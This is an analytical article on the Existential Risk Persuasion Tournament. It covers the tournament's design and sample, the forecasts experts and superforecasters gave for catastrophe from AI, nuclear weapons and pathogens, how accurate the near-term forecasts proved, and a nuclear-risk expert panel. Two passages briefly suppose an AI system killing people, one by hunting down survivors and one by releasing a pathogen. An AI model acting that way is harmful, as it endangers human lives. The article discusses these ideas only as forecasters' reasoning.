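The COVID-19 study provides some evidence of this kind of shortcut. Nineteen forecasters answered an anonymous survey afterwards, and seven admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though they put the average difference at only 15%. Seven forecasters also said they had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it might be wrong. Four thought the other team might be biased, and three thought they had information the other team lacked.

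Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams so that forecasters don't ignore information they think only they have. If each of 50 people on the other team independently has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But a team of 50 superforecasters might easily miss a fact that only AI researchers would know.

The paper also discusses how two friends on opposite teams could cheat by agreeing on their answers in advance. Organizers can make this harder by keeping team membership secret or using more than two teams.

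### Criticisms of the sample

The experts in the XPT were not typical of their fields. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members consider extinction from AI one of the world's most important problems. FRI's recruitment probably contributed to the high share. FRI posted the invitation on effective altruism's main forum, with an endorsement from William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, and asked for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally". AI researchers who had never thought about extinction had less reason to apply.

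According to the working paper, the experts who signed up may not represent their fields. The tournament had only 32 AI experts, but readers can easily misread phrases such as "AI experts think" as describing the whole profession.

A reported 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out before the end, which would leave about 39 experts and 72 superforecasters. If experts dropped out at the same rate in every field, only about 16 AI experts and 6 nuclear experts stayed to the end. The people who stayed may have differed from those who left, for instance by being more interested in forecasting or more worried about the risks.

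In 2024 The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published two evaluations of the working paper, the first titled *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Among other things, the evaluators wanted more statistical measures and tests, which are especially useful with groups this small because one or two people can move the median.

An 18-page version of the working paper, which is more than 700 pages long, appeared the next year in the *International Journal of Forecasting* as *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The Unjournal used an AI model, Claude 4.5, to compare the two versions. According to this comparison, some changes might reflect the evaluators' comments, but the authors had not adopted several major suggestions, including the extra statistics. The Unjournal added that the comparison could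 be wrong.

The journal version also interprets the tournament differently. The working paper's abstract presents it as a puzzle that the two groups' forecasts did not converge despite months of discussion and rewards for persuasion. In the journal version, Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when they don't expect anyone to check their forecasts soon. They point out that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

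The first observation has another possible explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable should give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and high ones for 2100. The second observation shows that these participants misjudged other people's opinions, but they could still be right about AI.

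## What the 2022 tournament forecast, and how little views moved

By the end of the tournament, the experts' median forecast was a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 9% and 1%. The table gives the median forecasts for each cause.

| Cause | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
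|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.85% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| All causes | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |

The experts in the first four rows specialize in the cause listed, and those in the last row come from all fields. Hadshar reports the AI figures, which are based on forecasts from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. The nuclear figures are from a Forecasting Research Institute post and are based on forecasts from 88 superforecasters and 13 nuclear experts.

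FRI asked about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens in two separate surveys, one before the tournament and one after, because its funders feared that discussing these risks could spread dangerous information. Participants answered without giving reasons. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that 14 biology experts answered the first survey but only seven answered the second. The figures in the table come from the second survey.

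The superforecasters' extinction forecasts for the four causes add up to less than 0.5%, about half their figure for all causes, and asteroids and other non-human causes add almost nothing. FRI asked about the total separately, and the medians of different questions need not add up, so the gap doesn't mean the superforecasters had some other major danger in mind.

### Where the two groups disagree

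In percentage points, experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. The largest ratio was for extinction from engineered pathogens, where the experts' median was 100 times the superforecasters', compared with 8 times for AI. But only seven experts forecast the pathogen risk, so one or two different answers could have changed their median a lot.

Dividing each extinction forecast by the matching catastrophe forecast gives a rough idea of how likely each group thinks a catastrophe would be to kill nearly everyone. The result is 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters on AI, 7% and 2% on nuclear weapons, and 33% and 1% on engineered pathogens. So on AI the groups mostly disagree about whether a catastrophe will happen, while on engineered pathogens they disagree much more about whether one would kill nearly everyone.

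Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that participants considered AI the most likely cause of extinction because it could deliberately hunt down survivors, whereas people in bunkers or on remote islands would probably live through a nuclear war. Some XPT teams, however, argued that an AI would have little reason to put great effort into killing isolated people who pose no threat to it.

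Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only a little of the gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. AGI here meant cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labor or would change the world as profoundly. On that assumption, the median forecast of human extinction by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. In the tournament, which did not assume AGI, the same people's median forecasts of extinction from AI were 0.225% and 2%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and still six times with it.

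The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that superforecasters and experts disagreed more about nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause, than about the chance of nuclear war. Some forecasters believed that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, and nuclear experts gave 4.5%, though only four of the experts answered.

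The groups came closest on catastrophe from natural pathogens, where forecasters can start from history. In the main tournament, participants also considered a milder event, a natural disease that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. Williams reports that teams most often put the historical rate at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the higher rate gives

$$1 - (1 - 0.0035)^{78} \approx 24\%$$

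Both groups' forecasts were well below this, and the reasons forecasters cited most often were modern medicine and better responses to outbreaks. At the 1% threshold, the biology experts' median was 8.14%, more than twice the superforecasters' 3.63%. At the 10% threshold, the experts gave a slightly lower figure than the superforecasters, but only seven experts answered that question, so the close match may be a coincidence.

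The biology experts' forecasts for engineered pathogens are hard to reconcile with each other. The experts gave a far higher chance of extinction than the superforecasters did but expected fewer large attacks. Their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, both for states and for other groups. The superforecasters' medians were 0.15 for states and 0.038 for other groups. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall forecasts to the specific ways a disaster could happen, or that they were thinking of a scenario that no question covered, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. They may also have expected most of the danger to come after 2050.

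Specialist knowledge does not seem to explain why experts gave higher forecasts than superforecasters for nuclear catastrophe. Nuclear experts and experts in other fields both gave a median of 8%, and experts on existential risk in general gave 7.24%, all about twice the superforecasters' 4%. For nuclear extinction, nuclear experts gave a median of 0.55%, which was higher than the 0.19% from experts in other fields but lower than the 0.7% from the general existential risk experts. AI experts gave higher forecasts for AI than nuclear or biology experts gave for the dangers in their own fields.

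Despite the gap, both groups gave AI the largest share when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. FRI also asked them to divide $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave the largest share to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI. Hadshar suggests they thought AI deserved less money than nuclear risk overall, but was more underfunded at the time.

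### The spread within each group

Forecasts varied even more within each group than the medians suggest. In FRI's data, the superforecasters' highest forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero forecast. Apart from two much lower answers, the AI experts' forecasts ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty. Their forecasts for 2030 varied more, spanning about ten orders of magnitude. The general experts agreed with each other most about 2100, but even their forecasts differed by a factor of ten or more.

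With answers this spread out, a median can depend heavily on who takes part. The median forecast for extinction from AI is 0.38% among all 88 superforecasters. Leaving out the ten who didn't answer the survey after the tournament, without changing anyone else's forecast, lowers it to 0.225%, a drop of about 40%. Doing the same with the eight AI experts who didn't answer the survey lowers the experts' median from 3% to 2%.

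Karger said in his interview with Luisa Rodriguez that nobody yet knows how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events.

### Who gave the highest forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found that participants who gave higher forecasts for one risk tended to give higher ones for the others, including AI, biological and nuclear risks. Some of this could be reasonable, since advanced AI might make wars and pandemics more likely, and someone who thinks governments handle emergencies badly has reason to worry about all three. But it could also reflect people's temperaments, or how they use small numbers. Someone who writes 1% for "very unlikely" will give higher forecasts on every question than someone who writes 0.001%. The wording of a question can also affect the numbers people give. For example, members of the public gave far lower figures when FRI asked for odds instead of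 percentages.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower risk forecasts. Hadshar reports the medians for the top fifth of each group. The top AI experts, only five people, gave a 3% chance of catastrophe from AI by 2100 and a 0.24% chance of extinction, compared with 12% and 3% for all AI experts. The top 16 superforecasters gave 1.82% and 0.088%, compared with 2.13% and 0.38% for all superforecasters.

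Superforecasters predicted other participants' views better than the experts did, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups did about equally well at predicting the experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Their better predictions would be a reason to trust their lower figures if people who understand others' views also forecast the distant future better, but nobody knows whether they do.

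Another, simpler explanation may be that people often assume others think as they do, so anyone whose own forecast was close to the superforecasters' median could have predicted that median well. A good score would then show that someone held a common view, which is little evidence that the view is correct. The Forecasting Research Institute later found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so accuracy on questions that have since resolved doesn't show which view is correct either.

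### How far views moved

FRI rewarded participants for persuading one another, but few changed their minds, even among the most active. The medians moved more on the pathogen questions. According to Williams, both groups' forecasts of extinction from natural pathogens fell about tenfold during the tournament. For extinction from engineered pathogens, the superforecasters' median also fell about tenfold while the experts' rose slightly, so the groups ended further apart. Both groups' forecasts of catastrophe from pathogens changed less.

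Persuasion is unlikely to have caused these changes, because FRI kept the questions out of the tournament's discussions. The medians could also have moved without anyone changing their mind, because half the biology experts and 16 superforecasters skipped the second survey.

OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the tournament's forecasts closed, and its more capable model GPT-4 the following March. When FRI contacted a few of the forecasters in May 2023, most had kept their earlier views despite these releases, according to Astral Codex Ten. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus raised their forecast of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15% between the summer of 2022 and the summer of 2023. Metaculus probably had more users who were already worried about AI than the tournament did.

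### Why so few people changed their minds

In their 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues say the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents, who adjust their probabilities each time they learn something new. They argue that participants instead looked for evidence to confirm their existing views, since nobody would soon check the long-run forecasts. As evidence, they cite the participants most worried about AI, whose forecasts were extreme only for the long run.

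But Bayesian agents could have stayed apart too. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and new evidence multiplies them by the Bayes factor:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{Bayes factor}$$

Suppose an expert puts the chance that AI will cause extinction at 3% and a superforecaster puts it at 0.38%. Both then learn something that is ten times as likely to be true if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. The expert moves to 24% and the superforecaster to 3.7%. Both have changed their minds a great deal, but the expert's odds are still about eight times the superforecaster's, as they were before. Discussion would bring the two closer if one of them had important facts that the other lacked, or if each treated the other's opinion as evidence.

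The short-run forecasts support the article's explanation only in part. The two groups gave similar forecasts of how well AI systems would do by 2030 on the MATH problems and two other tests, as the article's explanation would predict. Their forecasts of catastrophe from AI are harder to interpret:

| Catastrophe from AI by | AI experts | Superforecasters | Difference in percentage points | Ratio |
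|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 0.34 | 35 |
| 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 4.27 | 7 |
| 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 9.87 | 6 |

The disagreement grows in percentage points as the date gets further away, as expected if people are less careful when nobody will check their forecasts soon, but it shrinks as a ratio. This comparison tests the article's claim only indirectly, because the claim is about the participants most worried about AI, and not all the AI experts were worried.

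Participants' accounts suggest that many arguments were never properly discussed. The organizers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions each and encouraged them to look at more. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote about the tournament in a post that Astral Codex Ten quotes at length. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

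Many superforecasters told McCluskey they suspected that recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who didn't see how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which made the problem seem solvable, but he suspected there were other objections that the two of them never discussed.

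McCluskey also thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He saw only a small part of the tournament, but if other teams were similar, the experts may have had few facts that would have changed a superforecaster's mind.

Other participants described their experience in comments on FRI's announcement. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, but feedback from teammates often took more than a week to arrive, and by then this participant had forgotten most of the reasoning behind the forecast. This participant had about a dozen teammates, most of them anonymous, and thought that teams of three to five would have been more engaging. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements. A third commenter wondered whether strong team identities had made people more stubborn.

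Some participants were also careless. One participant recalled that only about a third of the group had joined the discussion. Another saw people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050.

These are the memories of a few people who chose to write about the tournament, and they don't rule out Karger and colleagues' explanation. A superforecaster who wouldn't look closely at McCluskey's argument may have been tired or may have wanted to avoid evidence against their own view. Poor discussion is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In 2023 FRI had 22 people, some concerned about AI and some skeptical of the danger, debate that subject alone, and the two sides still ended about 20 percentage points apart on the risk of an existential catastrophe.

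## How accurate the 2022 forecasts were by mid-2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) scored the forecasts in a September 2025 report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Participants had some reason to take the questions seriously, because FRI had promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

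Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts, and overestimated progress in climate technology, where experts were further off.

### Putting different questions on one scale

Some questions asked for a test score and others for a price, a quantity of carbon dioxide or a probability, so FRI compares participants in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores usually vary. The usual way to put a score on this scale is

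$$z_{iq} = \frac{\bar s_q - s_{iq}}{\sigma_q}$$

Here *s_iq* is person *i*'s penalty on question *q*, *s̄_q* is the average penalty on that question, and *σ_q* is the standard deviation of everyone's penalties on it. Someone with a score of 1 did one standard deviation better than average. A person's overall score is the average of their scores on all the questions they answered.

This method suits a tournament like the XPT, in which people answered different questions, because it compares each person only with others who faced the same question. But the average participant gets 0 even if everyone badly misjudges a question, so two groups can have equal scores without either being accurate.

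### AI progress

The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI systems had achieved by mid-2025.

| Test | What it measures | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solving competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Answering multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
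| International Mathematical Olympiad | Reaching gold level in a contest for the world's best high school students | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The first three rows must refer to a range of scores, presumably all those at least as high as the one AI reached, because the chance of any exact score is close to zero. On that reading, superforecasters gave at most a 10% chance of a result as high as the actual one in three of the four cases, and experts did so in one. A well-calibrated forecaster should see this happen about one time in ten.

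The Olympiad result surprised both groups most. Even a year after the tournament, a forecast of 2.3% would have looked reasonable, because no AI system could earn a single point at the 2023 Olympiad, according to *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025). Google DeepMind's systems reached silver level in 2024, one point short of gold, and several AI systems reportedly earned gold scores in 2025. The Olympiad sets new problems each year, so the systems could not simply have memorized the answers.

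The tournament's working paper gives some of the reasoning behind cautious AI forecasts. Teams that expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost less than $40 million argued that costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, and doubted that recent growth could last. The experts started with much higher figures than the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion.

The participants could have learned from an earlier contest. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, asked forecasters to predict the best AI scores on MATH and MMLU in June 2022, the month the XPT began. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they expected 12.7% on MATH, and many thought anything above 20% was extremely unlikely. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, but the best model reached 67.5%. In a second contest, forecasters again underestimated the scores for 2023, which were 69.6%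 on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were good, with the two results falling at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his ranges.

Both the experts and the forecasters in these contests underestimated progress, but accounts disagree about who did worse. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, the experts underestimated it more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) instead reports that the superforecasters, who worked through the forecasting company Hypermind, made the largest errors, and that machine learning researchers had improved by the second year. The accounts may differ partly because they reflect different years.

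Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared later forecasts with events up to the autumn of 2026 and found that superforecasters had again underestimated AI more than experts had. But people who follow AI closely can forecast it well over a single year. In a survey of 421 such people, described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts were close to the result on four of five benchmarks.

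### Green hydrogen and carbon capture

Both superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times that amount (0.32 million tonnes) and the experts 60 times (0.60 million tonnes).

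The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. They may therefore have done better on AI partly because they were optimistic about technology in general, and AI happened to be the field where progress was fast. People who choose to work on a technology may also be those who expect the most from it.

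The climate experts' errors don't show that the AI experts were merely lucky, because the two groups were different people with different training. An AI expert could have had good reasons to expect better language models even though a climate expert was too optimistic about factories. Researchers could test the optimism explanation by checking whether the individuals who predicted high AI scores also predicted cheap hydrogen.

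### Why the groups tied overall

The most accurate group of XPT participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations above the least accurate group, a difference that was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, this is the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. FRI compared superforecasters with experts forecasting in their own fields, so the experts' lack of familiarity with the subjects does not explain the tie.

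FRI also found that a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. Talent may not explain the whole gap, since XPT participants had months to work on their forecasts and could read their teammates' reasoning.

The tie is compatible with the experts' clear lead on AI because the four AI tests made up only 4 of the 38 questions. Suppose the experts had beaten the superforecasters by a full standard deviation on each of those four, and had lost by just 0.12 on each of the other 34. The average difference would have been

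$$\frac{4 \times 1 - 34 \times 0.12}{38} \approx 0$$

These numbers are invented, but they show how a small disadvantage on many questions can hide a large advantage on a few. An average over 38 questions is weak evidence of who forecasts better on any one subject, because it depends on how many questions the organizers wrote about each subject and how soon those questions resolved.

The experts' lead on AI is itself weaker evidence than it looks. Treat each AI result as an event that either happened or didn't. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a Bayes factor of 2.3 for MATH, 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the Olympiad. If the four results were independent, one could multiply these:

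$$2.3 \times 3.5 \times 2.2 \times 3.7 \approx 65$$

Someone who began with equal trust in the two groups' views of AI progress would then have ended up 98% confident in the experts'.

But the results were not independent. The same advances in large language models raised the scores on several tests, and MATH and the Olympiad both measure mathematical problem-solving. If a single cause explained all four results, they would count as one, with a Bayes factor between 2.2 and 3.7, and trust in the experts would rise from 50% to between 69% and 79%. The right figure is probably between that range and 98%, but finding it would require knowing how strongly the forecasters thought the four tests were linked. The four probabilities also leave out the other indicators of AI progress among the 38 questions.

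Even strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better would not show that they were right about extinction, because the two groups disagreed about more than how fast AI would improve. When both assumed AGI by 2070, the AI experts' median forecast of extinction was still six times the superforecasters' median.

### Simple rules and combined forecasts

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about slow-moving quantities whose trends persisted.

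On unlikely events, a short period gives the no-change rule an unfair advantage. Suppose an event really has a 3% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 3% gets a Brier score of 0.0009 if it doesn't happen, while the rule says 0% and gets a perfect 0. If it does happen, the forecaster scores 0.941 and the rule scores 1. Their long-run averages are

$$\text{forecaster: } 0.03 \times 0.97 = 0.0291 \qquad \text{rule: } 0.03 \times 1 = 0.03$$

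If an event has a 3% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 3% will score slightly better in the long run than a rule that always says 0%, but the rule will score better every time the event doesn't happen. Over ten independent questions like this, there is a 74% chance that none of the events happens and the rule scores better on all ten. The rule is also useless for deciding which disasters to prepare for, because it gives the same answer for all of them.

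This defense does not apply to quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who predicted much cheaper hydrogen could have looked up the current price and assumed less change. The algorithms' success on such questions suggests that people gave too much weight to reasons for change. On the AI tests, however, anyone who assumed that scores would stay at their 2022 level would have done badly.

FRI also tested the median of the participants' forecasts, which was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant. On a bell curve, that is the difference between the 50th percentile and the 84th. FRI found weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

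The size of the gain depends on how far people share the same errors. This is easiest to see with an average, which works in much the same way as a median. If each of *n* forecasts has an error variance of *σ*², and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, the error variance of the average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Averaging more forecasts shrinks the independent part of the forecasters' errors toward zero but leaves the shared part unchanged. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, averaging 80 forecasts removes nearly half of the variance, and adding another thousand would remove almost nothing more. Most participants erred in the same direction on AI, so taking the median could not correct the error.

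In an analysis of its own AI questions, the forecasting site Metaculus also found that both of its methods for combining forecasts clearly outperformed naive baselines. It published the analysis in response to a claim that its yes-or-no forecasts on AI were little better than chance. Those forecasts had a Brier score of 0.207, a modest improvement on the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Metaculus's forecasters did better on questions that asked for a number.

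### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

To see whose forecasts of catastrophe deserve more trust, FRI sorted participants into four equal groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' median forecasts of risk by 2100. It also calculated the correlation between participants' accuracy and their forecasts of each of several long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

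This result makes it hard for worried participants and skeptics to dismiss each other as poor forecasters. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts had tended to give lower estimates of risk, but those who were better at predicting events did not.

A modest relationship could still exist despite this result. If there is no true relationship, a sample of *n* people will still show a correlation larger than about 2/√*n*, in either direction, one time in twenty. That threshold is 0.15 for all 169 participants and 0.35 for the 32 AI experts alone, so a fairly strong link among the experts could have gone unnoticed.

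Noise in the accuracy scores makes any link between accuracy and risk views harder to detect. If scores on a second test of the same kind would have a correlation of *r* with scores on the first, the observed correlation with risk views is the true one multiplied by √*r*. Zhu and colleagues found an *r* of 0.58 for quantile forecasts. At that level, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as 0.15, about the smallest that a sample of 169 people could detect. The XPT's scores were probably noisier, because people answered different questions and several of those questions were related.

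The choice of questions also matters. Accuracy on the price of hydrogen may have nothing to do with understanding AI. But people who expect rapid progress in AI are likely to do well on the AI questions and also to worry more about extinction. If only those questions were used, a correlation between accuracy and worry might reflect that one belief instead of general forecasting skill. To separate the two, organizers would need questions that favor neither optimists nor pessimists about AI.

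*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay republished in 2026, argues that these probabilities do not come from any validated model or method. The essay accepts quantitative forecasts in general and objects specifically to those of existential risk from AI. The lack of correlation so far between forecasters' accuracy and their risk estimates supports part of this criticism. If the most accurate forecasters had agreed on a low risk, or on a high one, their record would have partly validated that view. But the result doesn't make every estimate equally good, since people can still compare the arguments behind them.

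### Questions due in 2030

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the Bayes factor will be 9 to 1 in the experts' favor. If he doesn't, it will be only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09 to 1, in the superforecasters' favor. Relying on Bostrom's judgment avoids a long argument over definitions, but his standard for AGI could decide which group the result favors.

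Other questions test AI's effects on the economy, which benchmark scores do not measure. They ask about:

- US spending on computer research and development
- the share of US economic output that comes from software and information services
- labor force participation in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries

Another question is when the first publicly known advanced AI will appear. If AI keeps improving quickly but economic figures barely change, superforecasters may prove wrong about the technology but closer to right about its consequences.

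The climate questions for 2030 cover global surface temperature and the share of electricity from solar and wind power, as well as hydrogen costs and carbon capture, which the 2024 questions also covered. Forecasters may have been wrong only about how soon hydrogen and carbon capture would progress, so their 2030 forecasts on these topics could prove more accurate than their 2024 ones.

FRI will also score forecasts of pandemics and nuclear war. Both groups expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030. That question is a better test of forecasting skill than the questions on outright catastrophe. For example, if AI causes no catastrophe by 2030, the Bayes factor in the superforecasters' favor will be only about 1.003.

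## A panel on the risk of nuclear war

Only 12 of the XPT's experts specialized in nuclear risks. In 2024 FRI and the Open Nuclear Network, an organization that works to reduce the risk of nuclear war, surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters. The experts' median estimate of the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 was 5%, and the superforecasters' was 1% (Williams, Karger and colleagues, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, 2024).

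### Who took part and what they forecast

Experts needed at least five years of work related to nuclear weapons policy, or two years and a graduate degree in a related field. The researchers looked for candidates through professional organizations, staff web pages and the author lists of reports. They also asked people to nominate two colleagues who would largely agree with their views on nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree. Of the 239 people who registered, 171 met the standard and 110 completed the first of two surveys.

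The sample probably represents its field better than the XPT's did, but it has gaps. Most of the experts worked at universities or think tanks, and few had government experience. Fifteen lived in Pakistan, but none in Russia or China.

In this study, a nuclear catastrophe is one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons that kill more than 10 million people within five years. The XPT's threshold was about 80 times higher, but 10 million is still far more than the 110,000 to 210,000 people killed in the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki combined.

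Forecasts varied widely. The middle half of the experts' forecasts ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 0.15% to 2.3%. The median among 401 members of the public was 10%.

Different views of nuclear deterrence don't seem to explain the gap. About a third of the experts and a quarter of the superforecasters called deterrence inherently fragile, a difference that could be due to chance. Views on deterrence also didn't clearly predict a person's forecast, though they had in Tetlock's 1997 survey.

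In the XPT, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk, but the results from this panel were mixed. The third of experts who best predicted the expert median for catastrophe gave a median estimate of 2%, compared with 25% for the worst third. But experts who were good at predicting their colleagues' forecasts of events before 2030 tended to give higher estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

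### What the forecasts imply about the years since 1945

If the risk is the same every year, a forecast *P* over *T* years implies an annual risk of

$$f = 1 - (1 - P)^{1/T}$$

The first survey took place in spring 2024, about 21 years before 2045. The table converts each median to an annual rate, then applies that rate to the 79 years since the bombing of Hiroshima.

| Group | Forecast to 2045 | Annual risk | Chance of at least one catastrophe in 79 years |
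|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.05% (1 in 2,100) | 4% |
| Experts | 5% | 0.24% (1 in 410) | 18% |
| Public | 10% | 0.50% (1 in 200) | 33% |

For comparison, the forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a report on nuclear risk in 2022, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year at 0.35%. They thought this was similar to the annual risk during the Cold War.

Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* points out that small annual risks add up for as long as nuclear weapons exist. The chance of a catastrophe would pass 50% after about 280 years at the experts' rate and about 1,450 years at the superforecasters' rate.

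None of the three rates makes the absence of a catastrophe since 1945 surprising. The probability of no catastrophe over that period is 0.96 at the superforecasters' rate and 0.82 at the experts', so the record favors the superforecasters' rate by a Bayes factor of about 1.17. Participants already knew this history when they made their forecasts, so readers who give weight to the forecasts and then adjust for the history would be counting it twice.

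The 79 years without a catastrophe rule out only very high risks, and can't exclude forecasts far above the experts' median. If the risk had been 3.7% a year, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for that long would have been 5%. The same rate would mean a 55% chance of catastrophe over the next 21 years.

Nor can it justify a forecast of 1%. Under the rule of succession, a formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, someone who began by treating every possible annual risk as equally likely, and then saw *n* years without a catastrophe, would put the chance over the next *m* years at

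$$\frac{m}{n+m+1} = \frac{21}{79+21+1} \approx 21\%$$

This figure is too high, because almost nobody would start out thinking that a 90% annual risk is as likely as a 0.1% one. But it shows that a low forecast needs reasons besides the absence of a nuclear catastrophe so far. Participants with low forecasts did give such reasons, arguing that leaders fear retaliation and that killing 10 million people would probably take attacks on several major cities.

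The situation also changed over the 79 years. The Soviet Union first tested a nuclear weapon in 1949, and nine countries have nuclear weapons now.

### Should near misses count?

Some participants tried to learn more from history by counting close calls, such as false alarms and accidents. The researchers showed them six lists with different totals. The longest has 24 incidents between 1956 and 2016. The shortest, by the analyst Bruno Tertrais, has three cases since 1945 in which someone very seriously considered using a nuclear weapon.

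A longer list makes history look more dangerous, but it also contains more incidents that ended safely. If *n* close calls occurred in *T* years without a catastrophe, the record makes it unlikely that the chance of catastrophe per close call is above about 3/*n*. (At that level, the chance that all of them would end safely is about 5%.) Multiplying by the number of close calls per year gives an upper limit on the annual risk:

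$$\frac{n}{T} \times \frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{T}$$

The number of close calls cancels out. Counting them therefore adds nothing unless people also know how close each one came.

They can still help a reader judge a forecast. If every catastrophe began with a close call of the kind on the longest list, the experts' median forecast would imply that about one in 160 such close calls ends in catastrophe, and the superforecasters' median about one in 840. Under Tertrais's stricter definition, the figures are one in 17 and one in 87. Someone who has studied the incidents may find some of these rates more believable than others.

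Judging how close an incident came to nuclear use is difficult, even with secret intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites the journalist Bob Woodward's account of a US intelligence assessment from fall 2022. The assessment put the chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 50% if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The troops withdrew before that happened, so the estimate was never tested. The report adds that calibrating such forecasts would take many cases of nuclear use and near misses.

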